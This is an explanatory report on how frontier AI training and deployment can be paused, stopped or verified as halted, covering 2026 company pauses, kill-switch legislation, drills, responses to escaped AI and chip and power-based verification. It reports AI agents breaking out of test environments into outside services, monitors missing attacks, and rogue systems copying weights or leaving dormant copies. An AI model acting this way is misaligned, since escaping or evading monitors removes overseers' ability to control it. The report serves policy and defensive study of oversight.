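The companies themselves made all six decisions, and every pause was partial. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The restart date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and the account of Anthropic's summer pauses comes from its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

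During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company says these flaws let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. It fixed them, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on 1 October. An 11-day stop can evidently be long enough to find and repair serious security faults, but it is much too short to learn whether a model has dangerous goals.

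Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI's August announcement names no outside party that confirmed the pause, though it says OpenAI intends to involve external organisations later. OpenAI disclosed the October restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. METR and Redwood had not verified that OpenAI's patches worked.

The cost of a pause depends on what the chips do in the meantime. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks wastes $84 million if each rents for $2.50 an hour. A company can avoid much of this loss by giving the chips other work, as OpenAI could have done in August. But then the data centre uses about as much electricity as before, and an observer outside the building sees no sign that anything has stopped.

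### What companies had promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on the risks of their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. However, each company chooses its own limits, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it kept a significant share of the work on the model paused and let the rest continue under its strictest security rules. This roughly fits the framework's commitment, but OpenAI had written those rules in the preceding weeks and judged its own compliance with them. The framework also lets the company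 relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead.

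That may be true, but it makes the promises weakest when the race is closest, which is when developers have the most reason to skimp on safety. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it is ahead, neither will pause.

Events in 2026 also suggest that written promises had limited influence on what companies did. Signs that Astra might reach the Critical level contributed to two of OpenAI's four pauses, but incidents contributed to all four. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic postponed its next model. Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a running model.

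### Power over products and power over training

The most forceful government halt of the year relied on export law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from that model and from Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order. After Anthropic trained a filter against that method, the government restored access in stages, and Fable was back worldwide on 1 July.

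A government can therefore take a product off the market in an afternoon, even without a law written for the purpose. But the order governed only who could use two finished models. Barring foreign staff would disrupt a company's research, though American engineers could continue a training run.

European law defines the regulator's powers more clearly but has a similar gap. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers must notify the Commission when a model's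 training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or when they know that it will, but the Commission has no clear power to stop the training run.

The threat of losing European customers may still deter a company from training a model it could not sell there, but it does much less to prevent the company from training one for its own research. Such a model could speed up work on its successors without becoming a product. It could also do harm during internal use, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did while running in an internal test.

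The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an explicit power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

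After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance by audit or inspection. The bill requires no such check before a restart and does not specify when a restart is allowed.

The power would also be available only after the secretary determines that an incident has occurred, such as sabotage of a shutdown command, concealment from a monitor, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and its list of required abilities does not mention stopping a training run. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

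Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about a seventh of its revenue. The government could also go to court to force the company to comply.

The bill was still in committee in late November. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a similar power, a legal duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state laws. Democrats take control of Congress next year, but they are likely to struggle, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), partly because Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. Amodei's request remains the broadest because it also covers training and internal use.

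Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and none fully specifies how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve and when to resume. The EU, for example, requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. South Korea provides for an emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only at an agency's request.

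Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had the technical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. With robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were more often missing. Most of these incidents had little in common with a dangerous training run, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often a halt of frontier AI would fail. But the pattern suggests that passing a law will not be enough for agents, because somebody also has to build the means of stopping them.

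### Kill switches and drills

The campaign group ControlAI wants three levels of kill switch. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* uses the term to mean a set of procedures more than a physical button. Companies would be able to shut down their own systems, and governments could stop several companies at once. Under an international arrangement, a leader who learned that models trained with a certain amount of computing were catastrophically dangerous could alert other leaders, and all of them would stop systems trained with close to that amount. ControlAI supports the AI Kill Switch Act, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

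The international switch is the least developed of the three, because the proposal does not explain why a government would believe a rival's alert or how it would know that the rival had also stopped. The most practical part is the drill, in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months and companies that failed to comply would face penalties.

A drill lasting ten minutes a year would add little downtime, since a service that works 99.9% of the time is already down for nearly nine hours a year. It would reveal forgotten servers, expired passwords and customers who had no backup, and it would accustom people to using the switch. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator,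 although a marked button was within reach. The man died ten days later. An engineer who would have to interrupt a run worth millions of dollars has more reason to hesitate than those passengers did.

The drill ControlAI describes would test only part of a halt. It covers services to customers, but many of the dangers of 2026 appeared in training and internal tests. A company that knows the date of the drill can prepare for it. A five-minute drill is also too short to show whether a hospital could manage without AI for a day.

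Two drills a year also provide little evidence of reliability. After ten years and 20 successful drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Companies could learn faster by stopping one cluster or service every week, on an unannounced day. A year of weekly drills without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%. Netflix has long used a similar program, Chaos Monkey, to shut down its own servers at random and check that its service keeps running.

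### Services that people depend on

Some systems are dangerous to stop abruptly. In a chemical plant, Perez notes, an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Much the same could apply to an AI service that a hospital uses to sort urgent scans or a bank uses to detect fraud.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives some idea of the disruption an emergency halt could cause. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A planned halt could do less harm than that unplanned one. But a worldwide halt of AI services might last for months, and customers could not switch to a competitor because competitors would have stopped too.

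Stopping training does not cause this problem, because no hospital relies on a model that is still being trained. This is a strong practical reason to stop training first and leave existing services running unless they are themselves the danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a gradual response. A company might slow the system down, disable one ability, or move users to an earlier version before shutting anything off. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. Reverting to an older model works well if the danger comes from a new capability, but it would not help if both versions had the same hidden fault, so Perez also wants fallbacks that do not use AI. Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that one AI failure does not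 spread through the whole system.

In most emergencies, a halt aimed at particular systems is better than a general one, because defenders use AI too. According to OpenAI's account of the July attack, Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the intruders. An order to switch off every advanced model would have deprived the victim of AI as well as the attacker.

### Misuse of the power to stop

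Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a government could use a kill switch fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies satisfy the official requirements and stop competing to do better.

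Thierer's first point is a strong objection to a switch for cyberattacks, which can be over within hours, but a weaker one to a power to stop training runs that last for months. His worry about misuse applies to both. During the mass protests of January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days. As more people rely on AI for news, advice and work, a ruler could use an AI shutdown in the same way, or threaten one to extract favours from a company.

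The June order shows how little a government may have to explain. The Commerce Department never published the order or its legal basis. It cited a way to bypass the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

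An intruder could misuse a switch as well. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. A central switch for the world's AI services would be a far more attractive target. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids creating one, because each company would carry out the orders itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers. But an uncooperative company could then delay carrying out an order.

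Dividing control among several keyholders reduces the risk of misuse but can make the switch harder to use in time. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands and each keyholder has a 90% chance of responding in time to a real emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that someone can misuse the switch | Chance that it works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| the only one | 5% | 90% |
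| any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| all three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring any two of three keys is better on both counts than relying on a single key. The figures are invented and assume that the keyholders are independent. If all three work for the same minister, three keys are not much safer than one. A company, a regulator and a judge would be better keyholders. One key could also be enough for a stop of a few hours, with a second needed to extend it, so that the response to an attack doesn't have to wait for a second keyholder.

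The AI Kill Switch Act has no such division, but it does provide for review. A company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. That is sensible in an emergency, but a mistaken order could keep a service offline for at least a week unless a court intervened. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

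The bill sets no time limit on an order. In American courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side usually expires within 14 days unless a judge finds good cause to extend it. The same rule for AI would require the government to justify a longer stop. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days in June, so the government would have had to show a judge its evidence before the last five days.

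## Stopping AI systems that have already spread

An AI company can usually stop a model on its own machines with a few commands. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that confidence in such an off switch assumes that people notice the danger in time, that the danger is confined to machines they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a greater hazard. These assumptions often hold for a model on known hardware, but they are much less reliable when the activity involves many machines, several countries or services that other people depend on.

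### What an off switch can miss

Noticing the danger in time is already difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the company had overhauled that system after the attack, once it knew what to look for.

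A developer can stop an AI agent that is acting in many places if the agent's model runs only on the developer's own machines. In July, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four outside services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Their model was running in OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company could have ended the attack if it had recognised it in time. But if a model copies its weights to machines that its developer doesn't control, each copy can run by itself, and the developer can shut down only the original.

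The effects can also outlast the AI that caused them. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. When agents from several companies act on one another's output, the combination can cause harm even though each agent works as designed, so no single company has a faulty agent to switch off.

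Even a known data centre may be hard to shut down if its owner refuses. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. They would probably have to go through the courts. Cutting grid power might not be enough, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

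Machines that a rogue system has taken over may also be doing useful work. If a copy runs on a hospital's server, disconnecting the server cuts off the patient records along with the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They think distributed systems can remain controllable if barriers between networks, rehearsed shutdowns and independent backups cover everything the AI is connected to.

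### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three responses to the worst case, in which a hostile AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. All three might have global reach, and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

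The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space to wreck the electronics that the AI runs on. Nobody can know how well this would work without doing it, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. The damage to power grids and communications could hurt people's ability to fight back more than it hurt the AI. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. If officials knew which sites to target, they could cut the power there instead, and the legal obstacles would be minor by comparison.

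The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the existing ones. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt a shutdown.

| Method | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from directing traffic to one another | nearly all the main backbone operators, most of them probably outside the United States | the AI might find routes through smaller or private networks |
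| Disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | stored copies would keep it working for about a day, and the AI could use the numbers directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links |

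Any of these would disrupt payments, emergency services, industry and the armed forces. A successful shutdown would contain the copies but not remove them, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The third option is to use AI against the rogue AI. Programs that Vermeer calls digital vermin would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another type, hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. A government would probably need an AI company's help to build either. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others and would do less damage, but calls it highly speculative. The defenders would have whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for hardware. But a program with enough autonomy to beat a capable opponent might itself escape control.

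Even a simple program of this kind can go wrong. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to remove another worm, Blaster, and install the missing security update. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, and a Welchia infection at the US State Department halted visa checks for several hours.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. The study is preliminary and does not cover local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer also expects that planning with other countries and companies before a crisis would create more options.

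### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An emergency of this kind might not look like an AI problem at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

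In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents did it. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

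In the first round, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could start a war with a country whose help it needed to contain the AI.

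Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. But in every session they questioned whether the government could carry out a large shutdown, or even knew which systems to shut down first.

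The exercise shows what experienced officials would want to know, but not which response would work, because their choices did not affect the scenario's events. The scenario also identified the culprit after a week. In July, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents, even though it could consult its own records. A government investigating an unfamiliar system on other people's machines could take much longer.

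### Containment short of the last resorts

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures at three levels of severity. The measures depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control or people have lost control by accident, for instance because many agents are interacting too fast for anyone to intervene.

| Class | AI that resists control | Accidental loss of control |
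|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | automatic kill switches, confinement to test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | emergency orders from regulators, separation of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | shutdowns across several countries |

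Disconnecting systems from each other may be enough to end an accident, much as a trading halt interrupts a market crash. Measures against accidents can therefore be automatic and easy to reset. But an AI that resists will adapt, so the authorities have to escalate and keep the restrictions in place until they have removed it. Gruetzemacher warns that such an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which could restart once the restrictions ended.

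Criminal software has already come back in this way. In January 2021, police in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, and in April they used their control of the network to delete its software from infected machines. By November, criminals were rebuilding it using computers that another group had infected.

Suppose a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every day and a worldwide clean-up removes 99% of them. The remaining 1% would return to the original number in less than seven days, because seven doublings multiply the copies by 128. A clean-up every five days would succeed, since the copies would multiply by 32 between rounds and each round would divide them by 100. That assumes each round still finds 99%, which is optimistic, because the surviving copies are likely to be the best hidden.

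Hardware would slow this growth, because a frontier model needs several advanced GPUs to run and relatively few companies own most of them. Cloud providers could agree in advance whom to call, how to check that a warning is genuine, and how quickly to suspend the accounts a rogue system is using. Governments could protect providers from lawsuits over mistaken suspensions. Such an agreement would do little about smaller models, private clusters or providers in countries that didn't join.

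The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block most of the addresses through which the worm's creators could have sent it commands. This largely kept the creators from using the worm, but millions of machines were still infected two years later. A cloud agreement might similarly contain a rogue AI without getting rid of it.

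Chips that run only with a valid operating licence would extend control beyond the cloud providers. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for such chips by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Versions of the technology exist, but designers would have to harden them against tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip included the technology. Older chips would still run without a licence.

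To protect critical networks, utilities and hospitals can separate essential systems from those that face the internet. They can also divide their AI agents into small groups, each with its own identity and limited permissions, as a security executive recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Staff could then cut off one group without stopping the others. Separation is never complete, though. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet.

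Backups such as paper records, manual controls and spare supplies make a network shutdown less harmful, and so easier to justify when the threat is uncertain. Suppose a shutdown would do 40 units of harm but prevent 100 if the threat is a real rogue AI. It is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 40% chance that the threat is real. If backups cut the harm to 10 units, a 10% chance is enough. This matters a great deal when nobody is sure what is behind an attack. Gruetzemacher would start with backups for food, medicines and power.

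Gruetzemacher thinks this kind of resilience is politically easier to achieve than a pause in AI development. That is plausible, because backups also help in floods, ordinary cyberattacks and wars. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that a defence able to stop a hostile superintelligence would work equally well against a rogue state or a company using one. But success at keeping hospitals open is little evidence that anyone could defeat a superintelligence.

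### Acting before it spreads

There may not be much time to prepare. Cybernews (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*) reports Amodei as saying that swarms of rogue agents could "take over the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Agreements between cloud providers might be ready by then, but national backup systems would not. Much of the preparation would still be useful if Amodei is wrong. Jackson (2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*) expects smaller AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life, so countries that can absorb them would keep more of AI's benefits.

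As with alarms about training runs, the least disruptive steps need the least evidence. A model's attempt to copy itself is reason enough for its developer to cut its connections immediately, but not for a government to shut down a country's networks, which may kill people. But if the government waits for conclusive evidence, a shutdown might no longer work. Once copied weights are out of reach, later action may never fully undo the escape.

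This approach works less well when an AI system spreads with everyone's permission. If thousands of hospitals and banks adopt the same agents, monitors have no escape to detect, and each new customer makes the system harder to switch off. Regulators should therefore act before adoption. They could require an essential service to run without a new AI system for several days, as a test, before relying on the system.

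## Checking that large-scale training has stopped

A government that orders its own companies to stop training needs to know whether rival governments have done the same. An announcement like the one OpenAI made in August 2026 is not enough. Most proposals for a halt would let data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors have to find out what the machines are doing, preferably without learning the owners' secrets.

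*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, surveys ways to check that large-scale training has stopped. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification to make cheating roughly a hundred times slower or more expensive. Most of the methods they describe need years of development, but they point out that access can often replace technology, because an inspector who is allowed to walk through a data centre and read the code does not need a sophisticated sensor.

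### Why chips are the usual handle

Unlike algorithms and datasets, chips can't be copied without a factory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and describes limiting compute as having a practical advantage because outsiders can detect, count and withhold chips.

Very few companies can make these chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now, though Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

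Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that proposals often use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

### From chips to a compute limit

A simple formula converts a number of chips into an amount of training:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them, running at 40% utilisation for a year, perform

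16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper's draft agreement would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, or if they work together on a task. The draft also has three limits on training compute. The last column of this table uses the paper's own assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which imply faster computing.

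| Limit | Rule above the limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Time on the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | ban on post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

In a year, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips could do 20 times as much training as the monitoring limit allows and twice as much as the post-training limit, but only a fifth of what the general ban allows. The cluster limit is therefore fairly good protection against someone secretly training a large new model. It is much weaker against someone improving an existing model, who could break the ban on post-training in ten weeks with hardware that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues call the limit "plausibly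 sufficient" in combination with restrictions on research, but accept that it may have to drop to eight chips, which would double the time needed to break the post-training ban to twenty weeks.

### The layers of verification

No single method covers everything, so most proposals combine several. Scher and Thiergart estimated the times in this table in November 2024, assuming that governments want the system to work.

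| Layer | What it measures | What it can prove | What it exposes | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | chips made, sold and moved | where each chip should be | customers and stocks | under 1 year |
| Satellites | buildings, cooling and power lines | that a large site exists | little | under 1 year |
| Inspection, seals and cameras | chips in a declared site | that chips have not come or gone | layout and hardware | under 1 year to count chips, up to 2 to monitor the perimeter |
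| Power sensors | patterns in electricity use | that a site is probably not training | how busy the site is | under 2 years |
| Network limits | data passing between groups of chips | that the groups cannot easily train one model together | volume of traffic | under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | whether a recorded job gives the recorded result | that the declared work took place | code, data and weights, unless the checking centre is secure | 1 to 5 years |
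| Security features in chips | a chip's location or activity | that the chip follows the rules | depends on the design | 2 to 5 years |

The verification layers that could be ready soonest mostly deal with where chips are. Layers that show in detail what chips compute take longer to develop and risk exposing more valuable secrets.

### Following chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is the easier half of the first layer. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow the chip through packaging and sale to a declared data centre. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to find and register all their covered clusters, and requires updates to the registers every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip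 counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which prevents a government from writing off working chips as scrap.

Chips that companies have already sold are a much bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for.

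Even a registry with 99% of all chips would leave out 202,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours if they were all in one place, but would be far less dangerous scattered in groups of 16. For a treaty, the number of missing chips and whether someone could bring them together therefore matter more than the percentage found.

Some of the missing chips will have been hidden deliberately. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in any sales record or bank transfer. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. Both problems strengthen his case for tracking chips early.

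### Finding data centres from outside

Satellite images can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

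In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can help where the utility cooperates, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw constant power.

The next table compares these findings with the formula, again assuming 40% utilisation. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

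| H100s at a hidden site | Can outsiders find it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | very unlikely | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | doubtful | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | usually, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | very likely, since hiding it is hard | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

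Banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP gives more protection against dangerous models than banning it above 10²⁷ FLOP, but is much harder to police. A site too small for satellites to pick out could break the lower limit within a month, while only a site too big to hide easily could break the higher one within a year or so. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants an AI treaty, so this conclusion weakens their own case.

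Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips, and use satellites, spies and employees' reports as a supplement. If inspectors track every new chip, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, so governments have to search for them only once, when the agreement starts. The hidden chips would also age, and AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so uncertainty about hidden sites would be greatest in the first years of a halt.

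### Inspection, seals and military sites

In a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They do not need to check every chip, because if 1% of the chips at a site were missing or swapped, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Between visits, seals on the racks and cameras at the doors would show whether anyone had moved equipment. The draft agreement suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours.

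Any camera or seal could be tampered with, and the inspectors who supply it might also use it to spy. Arms inspectors have long dealt with this by bringing several identical devices. The host picks some at random to take apart and the inspectors install the rest, so neither side has to rely on the other's word about what is inside the devices.

Military and intelligence agencies also own data centres, and they may refuse to let foreigners in. Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring at these sites, with fewer foreign visitors and stricter security rules for them. They admit that other countries may think this unfair. Those countries would also be less certain about the sites that worry them most.

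A simple exemption would be worse, because if a treaty let each military keep 1,000 H100s unmonitored, each could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A government could instead move its AI chips out of secret sites, so that inspectors would need only limited access to confirm that none remain. But Barnett notes that even a government that is complying would have difficulty proving that a closed site contains no significant number of undeclared chips.

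### Sensors for power and network traffic

A data centre's electricity use may show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers, which a count of the chips does not. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls regularly. Customers' requests arrive at random and do not produce this pattern.

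Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this beat even when it drifts. It needs only a meter that reads the building's power supply at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They also tested eight ways to hide training. One of them hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this method also increased the compute needed for training by 93–267%.

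All the power data came from a simulation, because the team had no recordings from a real data centre of this kind. The simulated training run used at least 90% of the site's peak computing load. A cheat might use only 1% of a site with 100,000 chips, which would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and the results do not show that the meter would detect this. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, testing 1,000 sites daily would produce about one false alarm a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

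Hiding a training run from the meter would take two to four times as much compute. Kimpson and colleagues call this expensive, and for a company it would be, but the increase is far below the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want against a determined state.

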